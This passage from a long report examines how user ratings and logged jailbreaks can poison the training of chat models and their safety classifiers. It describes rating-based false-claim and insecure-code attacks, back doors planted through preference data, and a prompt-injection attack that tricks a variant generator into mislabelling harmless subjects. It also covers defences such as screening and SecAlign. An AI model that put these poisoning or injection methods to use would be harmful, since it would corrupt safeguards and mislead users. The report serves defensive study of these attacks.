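| Annotators' labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Annotators' labels, users' ratings and public safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

A model trained on annotators' labels was more accurate than one trained on about four times as many user ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, because annotators also labelled the first test. Filtering out unreliable users improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. Adding the filtered ratings to the annotators' labels slightly improved the model's judgement of quality but reduced its accuracy on safety from 90.4% to 87.6%. The ratings may have been useful evidence of which answers people liked but poor evidence of which messages were safe.

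Users' conversations were still very useful when annotators supplied the labels. Xu and colleagues retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on labelled messages from the deployment. On a scale where 100 means catching every unsafe message without flagging any safe ones, its score on deployment data rose from 51.4 to 98.4. Part of the gain came from the old classifier having already screened the chatbot's answers, so any unsafe answer in the data was one it had missed. Retraining also lowered the classifier's score on one of four older tests, from 86.2 to 78.7.

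The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good answers 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. So a company can improve a chatbot with data from a deployment that attracts many trolls. However, most of the trolls in this case seem to have been entertaining themselves rather than using their ratings to plant a particular falsehood.

### Planting a false claim with ratings

An attacker who can only type prompts and rate answers may be able to plant a false claim in a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*. They tested Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used the similar-sized Qwen 2.5 as a check. Most of the training data was ordinary prompts, answers and ratings from a public dataset, and the rest came from the simulated attacker.

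Most of the experiments used KTO, a form of preference tuning that learns from individual thumbs up and down without a separate reward model. For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO tracks how far training has changed the answer's probability:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the probability before tuning and π is the current probability. If an answer's probability rises from 5% to 50%, r is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. KTO raises r for answers that get a thumbs up and lowers it for answers that get a thumbs down, but it has no way to check whether those answers are true.

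The attacker doesn't need to write an answer if the model sometimes gives the false one by itself. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The attacker makes the false answer more likely by giving it a thumbs up and giving true answers a thumbs down.

This works best when the model gives both answers fairly often. Collecting 200 false answers takes about 200,000 conversations if the model gives one in every 1,000 attempts, but only about 465 if it gives one 43% of the time. Hillel and colleagues measured the 43% rate on OpenAI's GPT-5, using prompts that encouraged the model to vary its answer. The test shows that an attacker can also get false answers to rate from a much larger model, although the researchers didn't retrain GPT-5.

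The ratings came from artificial conversations, so they would be of little use to an attacker if they affected only the model's behavior in such conversations. Hillel and colleagues therefore tested the retrained model on ordinary questions. In the main experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples (a 10% poisoning rate). The model had to choose between a true statement about an invented animal and the attacker's false one. It chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterward, or 65% when the attacker's conversations more closely resembled the test question.

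A similar attack with false financial news, such as a sudden fall in the US stock market, raised the rate from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only general ability would probably miss the change.

Adding ordinary training data did little to protect the model. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The result fits *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

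This seems to contradict SafetyMix, where the error rose steadily with the share of false labels. The difference may come from what the honest users labelled. Everyone in SafetyMix labelled messages for the same task, so correct labels directly counteracted false ones. In the experiment with financial news, most of the clean examples were unrelated to the attacker's claim, so they did little to counteract it. Honest ratings should protect a model better on subjects that many people ask about than on an obscure company or person.

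### Multiple-choice tests and open answers

These multiple-choice results probably overstate what the attacker achieved. Users mostly ask open questions, and when the researchers did the same, the attack seldom planted a false fact. They tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with poisoning rates of 10% to 40%, and the model kept returning to what it had learned before the attack. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, a share that an attacker is very unlikely to supply in a company's ratings, the model repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers.

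The results were different when the attacker rewarded insecure code, which switched off a check on the identity of the website it connected to. With only 200 poisoned examples, the retrained model included this weakness in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to instill a new belief. Code without the check is common enough that a model's training data will have included it. An attack through ratings may therefore be most dangerous when it reinforces an existing bad behavior, such as complying with a certain kind of harmful request.

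The result also depended heavily on the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data with DPO, which trains the chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They report an effect of 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO and conclude that the weakness is not specific to one method. But 11% is much smaller than a rise from 5% to 65%, so their evidence that DPO is vulnerable too is weak.

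*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, an attack through DPO succeeded 30% of the time on the Pythia model and 7% of the time on Qwen. The models had learned to favour the attacker's answers in comparisons, but this only partly carried over to what they wrote. DPO only has to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one, so that answer can still be unlikely overall.

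In earlier attacks, the attacker could generally choose the answers as well as the ratings, which an ordinary user can't do. In 2023, Wan and colleagues changed how models treated a chosen phrase by adding about 100 poisoned examples to the data that taught them to follow instructions. Others, including Baumgärtner and colleagues, poisoned pairs of rated answers. *PoisonBench* (2024) provides a standard test for attacks that insert chosen content or make a model less helpful or honest. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack that poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small text-and-image model kept working through five rounds of training on the same data.

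Hillel and colleagues assume the attacker has less access, but they simulated the feedback. They didn't test whether a company would accept hundreds of ratings on one subject from a single account, or whether limiting the number of ratings per account would stop the attack.

### Larger models with a separate reward model

A separate reward model makes the attack harder because the company does not train the chat model directly on the rated answers. The attacker must first train the reward model to score the false answer highly. The chat model must then produce that answer during its own training for the high score to have any effect.

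Work by Rando and Tramèr in 2023 suggests that the second step makes the attack harder. They planted a back door that made a model obey harmful requests. Mislabelling 0.5% of the preference data was enough to badly damage the reward model's judgement, but the chat model reliably acquired the back door only when around 5% was mislabelled.

The best public evidence from a live product also comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether Meta AI users would react to an answer with a heart. They used it alongside two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter chat model.

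At each training step, the chat model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored best. If the model includes a weakness in 10% of its programming answers, at least one of the four will contain it 34% of the time, and a poisoned reward model can then reinforce it. If the model makes an invented claim once in 10,000 answers, the chance is only 0.04%. This kind of training should therefore be less likely to teach new falsehoods than to reinforce existing bad habits. Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern without a reward model.

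As with active learning, selecting training examples can still increase an attacker's influence. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. An attacker's hearts would therefore be about a hundred times as common in the training data as in the traffic.

The finished model also learned an unintended pattern. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. When the heart reward strongly influenced training, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye for no reason. It received 28% more hearts than before, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A large model can therefore learn a misleading pattern from ratings even through a separate reward model. However, this pattern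 appeared across a huge number of honest ratings, and a few hundred hostile ones might have had no visible effect.

Honest ratings can also weaken safety training. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Learning from users also went wrong without an attacker in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly flattering. Han and colleagues tried filtering out ratings that discouraged safe behaviour, but this helped only slightly. They kept these ratings, including adversarial ones, and relied on the safety reward model to counteract them.

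Han and colleagues had experts label the data for the safety reward model, so users' ratings could not change its scores. But the safety model can counteract only the kinds of harm its training covers. It might penalise an answer that helps a fraudster but miss a false statement about a company's finances. The model trained on hearts might also miss the false statement, since it was poor at telling factual answers from inaccurate ones.

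Like OpenAI's check on its labellers, the SafetyMix filters can miss consistent errors, which coordinated attackers can introduce deliberately. Suppose an attacker submits 200 consistent ratings on an obscure subject, and the company splits the data randomly into five parts. Each checking model trains on four parts, which contain about 160 of the hostile ratings, and its predictions may match the other 40 or so in the fifth. Keeping all of a user's ratings in the same part would solve this for one account, but not for coordinated accounts that look unrelated. Training the checking model only on labels from trusted annotators is safer, provided those labels cover the subject.

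A commercial chat model with a separate reward model is therefore probably much harder to influence than Zephyr was, especially for an attacker who wants to plant a new fact. But the remaining risk is unknown, because none of these experiments added a few hundred hostile ratings to a large commercial pipeline and measured the model's open-ended answers afterward. Size alone may not protect a model. Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to their attack, although the largest had only 11 billion parameters.

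A company can avoid much of the risk by using ratings to choose which answers annotators check, instead of treating the ratings as labels. If a hostile user gives insecure code a thumbs up, an annotator then checks the code and can mark it as insecure.

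## Retraining on logged jailbreak attempts

A logged jailbreak can become training data without anyone rating it. When a jailbreak gets past a safety classifier, the company can retrain the classifier to catch it. A classifier learns little from one example, so in a method called rapid response, a language model writes many variants of the jailbreak and the company trains the classifier on those too. This can block a new kind of attack within hours, but it also gives whoever wrote the original jailbreak some influence over every variant.

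### How rapid response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed the method because fixed defences kept failing, some within hours of their release. They suggested that companies accept that some attacks will succeed, and concentrate on noticing them and reacting quickly. Their version has four steps:

1. Notice a jailbreak. A classifier that works during a chat has to be fast, so slower models or human reviewers look for harmful answers afterwards.
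2. Generate variants. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else harmful. In the experiments, a version of Llama 3.1 made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. Fine-tune the classifier. For most of the chat models tested, the training set had about 6,000 jailbreaks and variants, labelled harmful, and as many harmless prompts from WildChat.
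4. Recalibrate the threshold. The classifier blocks prompts that score above a threshold, and retraining shifts the scores. The researchers therefore moved the threshold until the system's refusal rate was the same as before.

Without the last step, a retrained classifier could seem better at catching attacks just because it blocked more of everything. Suppose the old classifier blocked 2% of harmless prompts and the new one blocks 3% at the same threshold. The company raises the new classifier's threshold until it also blocks 2% of harmless prompts, then compares how many attacks each version catches.

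Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak strategies on three chat models. Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate (the share of jailbreaks that get a harmful answer) by a factor of more than 240. It cut the rate by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of the same strategies, which imitated attackers adapting to the new defence. Across both kinds of attack, adding the full set of variants to the original training examples lowered the success rate from about 12% to about 1.3%.

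These results date from 2024 and cover software-generated attacks on chat models much weaker than today's. The test of harmless prompts was also fairly easy. Its prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the low refusal rate partly reflects how well the classifier had adapted to that dataset. Filters had removed inappropriate messages from the WildChat prompts, so the test probably included few prompts from people such as crime novelists and nurses, whom a classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

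Generating variants can also go wrong without an attacker. In one published example, Llama was supposed to write a jailbreak that asked for bomb-making instructions, but it asked how to use household items to build a device that would warn a community of an emergency. If a company labels every variant harmful without checking, a classifier trained on variants like this one learns to block reasonable questions.

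Rapid response is a poor defence when a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the company reacts only after somebody has succeeded. It also depends on the company noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew how the method worked might design attacks to exploit it.

### Anthropic's use of rapid response

Anthropic made rapid response part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections introduced with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, depending on how serious it was. It expected to find jailbreaks in production traffic by checking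 stored conversations with slower classifiers, and elsewhere by paying outsiders to report them through a "bug bounty" and hiring firms to watch forums and black markets.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This split is realistic because a company can only train on past attacks. But all the prompts came from the same red-teaming work, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

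Retraining also made the classifier block more harmless biology questions. On graduate-level biology questions from GPQA, a public test, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought adding harmless examples of advanced biology would probably fix this.

Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Overall, Anthropic expected adjustments to its classifiers to take one to ten days in many cases, and entirely new defences to take weeks or months.

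In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that jailbreaks found by bounty hunters and outside testers "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", though it had fixed all but the most recent. It had not learned of any publicly known "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful questions in a field, since May 2025.

According to the same report, Anthropic has changed where it looks for jailbreaks, at least those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The company had put less emphasis on checking stored conversations because the results were not useful enough to act on. But it could monitor and train on the attempts of approved bounty hunters, who sign a confidentiality agreement and test the system on eight harmful biology questions. More than 100 were active in an average month. People who have signed an agreement and hope to be paid are less likely than anonymous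 users to submit poisoned examples, although approval does not prove good intentions. The eight questions also cover a much narrower range of misuse than production traffic does.

A case from June 2026 shows the drawbacks a hurried update can have. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

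The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As in the biology test, the extra false positives were on subjects close to the attack. Anthropic does not say how many there were, or whether it trained on generated variants. Another company's researchers reported the jailbreak, so this is evidence of how fast Anthropic can retrain, not of how well it finds jailbreaks in its logs.

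### Sangfor's self-updating guardrail

The most detailed public account of rapid retraining in production comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Its guardrail is a small, 1.7-billion-parameter safety classifier that screens the conversations of its customers' AI systems. Ming and colleagues describe how the company automated most of the work of updating the guardrail. Staff had previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and could handle three or four a month.

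Sangfor looks for new jailbreak techniques and new kinds of harmful content. Staff collect jailbreak techniques from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums. They write a description of each technique and attach at least 30 examples.

New harms mostly come to light when a customer complains. A bank, for instance, might notice that the guardrail is letting through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor also searches its traffic for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training set, using the score

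s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

Here φ turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the sum covers the k = 10 training examples nearest to conversation x. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing, so a high score indicates an unfamiliar subject. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, each scored against the others. It then groups these conversations and passes large groups to staff, who decide whether each group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

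Once staff confirm a threat, language models generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique, the models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to requests from Sangfor's own collection. One technique disguised harmful requests in classical Chinese, so the models also rewrote harmless requests the same way, to train the guardrail not to block a message for its style alone. For gambling, the harmful examples help people gamble, and the harmless ones discuss the same games but discourage gambling.

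Additional models check the format and label of each example and the balance of the whole batch. The current guardrail then judges every example eight times. Sangfor keeps all the examples that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and some of the easy ones. This selection corrects for whether the guardrail flags too much or too little. On role-play jailbreaks, the original guardrail caught 97% of the harmful requests but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones, so it mainly needed harmless examples. On gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests, so it mainly needed harmful examples.

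The company then retrains from the original base model on everything it has kept from every round. If a round goes badly, the company can return to the previous version. But a poisoned example that goes unnoticed in one round stays in every later training set until somebody removes it.

| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples | 2 hours |
| Models generate about 4,000 training examples | 5 hours |
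| Models check and select the examples | 3 hours |
| Sangfor retrains the guardrail | 6 hours |
| Extra training, in two of the six rounds that the paper describes | 8 hours |

An update therefore takes 16 to 24 hours. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor used the system on 15 new threats, and it dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models wrote poor examples in that language, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

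Ming and colleagues measured the guardrail's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content caught, on a scale from 0 to 100. On false claims about territorial sovereignty, the score rose from 22 to 99. Sangfor tested its own product, mostly on its own traffic, which may have inflated the results. But the final guardrail also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of jailbreaks that the researchers reproduced from other people's published work. They had no comparable outside test for new kinds of harm. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, not long conversations.

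### Harms that look ordinary

Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when a detector flags prompts that differ from normal traffic. The detector can flag a request in classical Chinese because the language is unusual, but a false claim about a disputed border can be written as an ordinary sentence. On two kinds of misinformation, about territory and about physical dangers, the detector flagged nothing, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained. Its F1 scores were 19 and 70, compared with about 99 on both for Sangfor's final guardrail.

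On the other four threats, the detector reacted to only between 20% and 60% of the examples. The researchers then let AdaptiveGuard train on the whole batch that Sangfor's system had generated, which should have helped it, but its results were still worse on all four.

Sangfor's system had human help in this comparison, though. Staff had confirmed each threat and prepared examples of it, while AdaptiveGuard had to find the threat automatically. Part of the gap on misinformation therefore comes from customers' complaints and the staff's response to them. Searching by meaning should work better than searching for odd-looking text, but it could still miss a new harm on a familiar subject.

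Sangfor could let its system start a round of retraining automatically, but Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation because, they say, it keeps the starting examples clean and makes the process "hard to poison". They did not test this claim. Staff review the few dozen examples that start a round, and only models check the thousands that follow, so resistance to poisoning depends largely on whether a hostile example can look acceptable to staff and still affect the result.

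### Poisoning a classifier with jailbreaks

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who can only submit jailbreaks and can't alter the harmless training examples or change a label. Each submission must also still work as a harmful request, because a separate model checks it before the company uses it.

The researchers mostly followed Peng's design with newer models. They used Google's Gemini to turn 900 jailbreaks into 3,000 variants, added 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, and used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier.

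The attack relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a text it was only supposed to process. Each poisoned jailbreak contained instructions meant for Gemini. When Gemini followed them, it wrote harmless text on a subject the attacker had chosen instead of a variant of the jailbreak. The pipeline labelled everything from Gemini as harmful, so an attacker who controlled only a prompt could get an ordinary question about contract law into the training set with a "harmful" label.

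If N is the size of the training set, α the average number of variants per jailbreak and p the poisoning rate, the attacker needs

r = p × N / α = 0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33 ≈ 18

submissions to shape 1% of the training set, or about 60 examples. The true share was somewhat lower, because Gemini did not always obey.

The table shows how often the retrained classifier flagged harmless exam questions at this poisoning rate. The researchers attacked one subject at a time.

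| Subject the attacker targeted | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |
| Average for targeted subjects | 77.8% |
| Average for other subjects | 4.7% |

A classifier that went through rapid response without poisoning flagged almost none of these questions. The damage usually stayed close to the target, though the attack on econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning. In another experiment, the classifier flagged at least 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT. A company could use such an attack to get questions that mention a rival blocked on someone else's assistant.

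The attacker's law questions and the test questions came from the same collection of exams, so the 98% applies to questions written in that style. Someone asking how to get a deposit back from a landlord might be blocked less often. But when the researchers targeted a format, such as multiple choice, the effect carried over almost fully to questions from a different test, so the classifier had not simply memorised the exam.

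Huang and colleagues also found that poisoned jailbreaks can make a classifier miss most harmful requests under certain conditions.

### Why a few submissions have such a large effect

Generating variants gives the attacker more examples, but how much this helps depends on how many other jailbreaks the company has. In this experiment, the attacker supplied 18 of the 900 jailbreaks, or 2%. Gemini increased the number of poisoned examples to about 60, but the attacker's share stayed at about 2%.

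The share grows when a company has few examples of a new attack, the situation rapid response is meant for. In Peng's experiments, a single jailbreak could lead to 1,000 variants in a training set of about 12,000 examples. If that jailbreak were hostile and its instructions always worked, the poisoning rate would be about 8%. Huang and colleagues warn that a single submission can grow into hundreds of poisoned examples. That warning fits a case like this better than their own experiment, where each submission produced three or four.

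The other part of the explanation is shortcut learning, in which a classifier uses any feature that helps separate the two labels. OpenAI's classifier did this when a "#" raised a text's hate score. Suppose five of the 3,000 harmless prompts and 60 of the examples labelled harmful are about professional law. Then 92% of the legal questions in the training set are labelled harmful, and a classifier that treats legal language as a warning sign will fit its training data very well.

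Adding harmless legal questions to the training set may not be enough to fix this. With 500 more, only about 11% of the legal questions would have the wrong label, but the researchers also poisoned the classifier against everyday requests, which the harmless half of the training set represented well. Across these experiments, the classifier flagged a reported 39% to 88% of ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues suspect that harmless examples would have to outnumber poisoned ones by orders of magnitude, which could make the classifier slower to learn about new attacks.

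The hidden instructions caused most of the false positives. When the researchers added the names of AI products to jailbreaks but left out the instructions for Gemini, the classifier flagged between 6% and 9.5% of harmless questions that mentioned those names. A jailbreak that mentions ChatGPT is still recognisably a jailbreak, so the classifier has better features to learn from than the name.

Recalibrating the threshold would not reliably solve the problem. If 0.5% of harmless traffic is about professional law and the classifier flags nearly all of it, the overall false positive rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The company could easily miss this unless it measured the rate for each subject separately. If the attack affects all kinds of requests, the company will notice, but raising the threshold to restore the old refusal rate would also let more jailbreaks through.

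### Two defences against poisoned jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues first tried using a small version of Gemini to screen each jailbreak for hidden instructions before the other model wrote variants. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Its performance varied with the target, and it missed 24.1% of the submissions designed to make the classifier block coding tasks.

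At the average rates, screening in the main experiment would have stopped 16 of the 18 poisoned jailbreaks and rejected about 34 of the 882 clean ones. About two-thirds of the rejections would be mistakes, but losing 34 of 882 clean jailbreaks would matter little to a company. The two poisoned jailbreaks that got through would produce six or seven training examples instead of 60. It is unclear how much harm so few examples could do, and an attacker could compensate by submitting more poisoned jailbreaks.

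A company should discard the jailbreaks that the screening model flags instead of trying to clean them. When the researchers had a model remove the suspicious part, it deleted the entire text in 35% of cases and left traces of the hidden instructions in 56%.

The other defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to ignore instructions embedded in the text it processes. SecAlign ignored the attacker's instructions, and the share of law questions flagged fell from 98% to 0%. The researchers report this result only for the attack on professional law. They also suspect that a specialised model would write worse variants than a leading general-purpose one. This could matter, because in Peng and colleagues' tests, switching from the weakest generator to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%.

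The researchers tested both defences with handwritten instructions that they did not adjust in response to the defences. Huang and colleagues stress that a real attacker would keep trying, and they cite other work that has defeated both SecAlign and models that screen for prompt injection. They expect automated attacks to find instructions that work on any generator. The 0% therefore shows that SecAlign stopped this attack, but it is little evidence of how well SecAlign would stop a determined attacker.

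A company can also check what the generator writes. Hidden instructions may be hard to spot in a long jailbreak, but an ordinary law question is easy to recognise in a set of supposed jailbreaks. If 60 of 3,000 variants are poisoned, someone who reads 150 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This would also catch accidental failures such as the emergency warning device. Models in Sangfor's pipeline already check whether each label is right, and the pipeline takes the requests behind its jailbreak examples from its own collection, so an attacker has less control over the subject. Nobody has published a test of either measure against poisoned submissions.

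The experiments may overstate the danger to a company like Anthropic. The poisoned classifiers took only prompts as input, whereas Anthropic has developed classifiers that evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it. An attacker might find it harder to pass off a harmless question and answer as an attack. Anthropic also trains its classifiers largely on synthetic examples generated from written rules, so 1% of a rapid response dataset could be a much smaller share of its total training data. Still, before publishing, Huang and colleagues informed the developers whose live systems they thought might be affected.

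### Whether speed, generalisation and robustness conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response can't simultaneously adapt quickly to new attacks, generalise well enough to keep harmless requests working, and withstand manipulated training data. In their view, current designs favour the first two at the expense of the third.

The experiments show that one design is vulnerable, but not that every design must be. The SecAlign result counts against the claim that the three goals are incompatible, since a different generator stopped the attack without adding a slow step. Even if a better attack defeated SecAlign, that would be a failure to solve prompt injection, and it would not follow that the goals are incompatible.

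If a classifier can learn a new attack from one stranger's submission, that submission must be able to change the classifier a great deal, whatever the stranger's intentions. A company therefore can't learn quickly from individual submissions and be immune to hostile ones unless it has some other way to identify the hostile ones. Differential privacy involves the same trade-off between learning from one person's data and limiting its influence.

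Checking submissions and variants is the most practical approach, and it doesn't have to take long. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours on an update that takes at least 16 hours. Anthropic can train a classifier in under an hour but may wait days to deploy it, so spending an afternoon reading variants would rarely delay deployment.

When even a few hours matter, a company could start with text patterns that match known jailbreaks, which are simpler than retraining. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write such patterns. Written from one example of each strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 15, though they worked less well on altered versions. A hostile submission could lead to a bad pattern too, but reading and deleting a pattern is much easier for staff than finding and undoing a false association in a retrained classifier.

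## How attackers and defenders change each other's data

A company that retrains a classifier once can treat its log as a fixed record of what people try. Repeated retraining is harder because people react to each release. Attackers look for another jailbreak when theirs stops working, while harmless users rephrase a blocked question or give up. The next log includes these reactions, so the company retrains partly on the effects of its last update.

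### When yesterday's log shows an improvement

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attacks a week, 900 in style A and 100 in style B. The classifier catches 80% of the A attacks and 10% of the B. The company has far more examples of A to learn from, so retraining raises the catch rate for A to 95% and leaves B at 10%. Attackers then find that A rarely works, and many switch to B.

| | A attacks that get through | B attacks that get through | Total |
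|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, old mix (900 A, 100 B) | 180 | 90 | 270 |
| New classifier, old mix (900 A, 100 B) | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| New classifier, new mix (450 A, 550 B) | 22.5 | 495 | About 518 |

The update halves the number of successful attacks when tested on last week's log, but nearly doubles it in use. The gain disappears once about 159 of the 900 style A attacks become style B attacks. Even if half of the 450 attempts that leave style A stopped, about 315 attacks would still succeed.

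The log of caught attacks is misleading too. It shrinks from 730 attacks to about 483, so the company might think attackers are giving up. Only 11% of the logged attacks use style B, although B now accounts for 55% of attempts.

The company would have done better to raise the catch rate for B to 50% and leave A at 80%. After the same shift in attacks, 365 would have gotten through instead of 518, and attackers would have had less reason to switch. This update would have looked much worse on the old log, where 230 attacks would have gotten through instead of 135.

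### Attackers as players in a game

Researchers studied this problem in spam filters and credit scoring long before chat models. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024) traces the idea to work on adversarial classification by Dalvi and colleagues and by Brückner and Scheffer. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification, in which people change the data a classifier receives to get the result they want. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) gives the example of spammers, who want their mail to reach the inbox and don't want to damage the filter for its own sake. Most people who write jailbreaks probably have similar aims, unlike those who poison training data.

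In the standard model, someone who starts with text x sends the version x′ that maximises

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

In this formula, θ is the classifier's settings, u is the value of the result and c is the effort of changing the text. Suppose a harmful answer is worth ten hours of an attacker's time. Before the update, switching from style A to style B raised the chance of success from 20% to 90%, a gain worth seven hours. After the update, switching raises it from 5% to 90%, a gain worth eight and a half hours. An attacker who needs eight hours to learn style B will now switch.

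In the model, the company usually leads by releasing a classifier, and attackers follow by responding to it. A leader should choose the classifier that will work best after attackers respond, like the update that improved detection of B. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a company can become the follower by retraining much faster than attackers adapt. Rapid response may put a company in this position. The company can then concentrate on attacks that people actually use, but the attackers decide which weakness it works on next.

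### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) applies the theory to language-model guardrails, because a deployed defence changes the attacks that the company then collects.

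Let D(θ) be the data people produce while classifier θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the classifier's error on example z. Each round of retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A classifier θ* is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about gives the same classifier back:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ*)

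Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently smooth loss with a single, well-defined minimum, retraining reaches a stable classifier if

ε < γ/β

- ε limits how much the data can change when the classifier changes.
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones.
- β limits how much a change in the data or the settings can alter the direction in which training pushes the classifier.

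Retraining is guaranteed to settle on a stable classifier only if people react weakly enough to each update for the next round to correct for it. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time and falls to about 3% of its original size or less after five rounds. If it is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, and retraining may never settle.

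Jailbreaks could easily violate the condition because they tend to either work or fail. A slight change to a classifier can disable a popular jailbreak, and everyone who copied it from the same forum then has to switch to another at the same time. The data change a lot after a small update, so ε is large.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which retraining never settles. A model must guess a number between 0 and 1. If it guesses 0.5 or more, the right answer becomes 0, and if it guesses less, the right answer becomes 1. Retraining makes the model alternate between 0 and 1 forever, always wrong. A company would have the same trouble if there were two styles of attack, each release could block only one, and all the attackers then switched to the other. Each release would stop every attack in the previous log but wouldn't stop any of the attacks made after it came out.

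The best guess in this example is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each round instead of 1. Retraining would move the guess away from 0.5, because the data collected there make 0 look like a better guess.

A classifier can also be stable but ineffective. Suppose a company trains only on the attacks its classifier caught, and all the attackers have switched to a style it always misses. The training data gains no new attacks, so retraining doesn't change the classifier, and every attack still gets through.

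Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable classifier is close to the best one when people react only weakly. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds that the type of reaction matters too. In a simple regression problem, retraining reaches the best model if people's reactions shift only the average of the data. If the reactions also change the spread of the data, retraining can settle on a worse model, and with limited samples it may not settle at all.

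Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) that retraining on data from several earlier releases reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems than retraining on only the latest data. In the guessing example, combining the data from two successive rounds gives a guess of 0.5. Sangfor already retrains on its examples from every round.

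These guarantees do not apply directly to a modern safety classifier. Neural networks generally lack the simple loss that the proofs require. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data, but attackers learn from one another between releases. The theory therefore explains how retraining can go wrong, but not how often. To estimate how often, a company needs evidence about each way its releases change the log.

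### Attackers who move to the gaps

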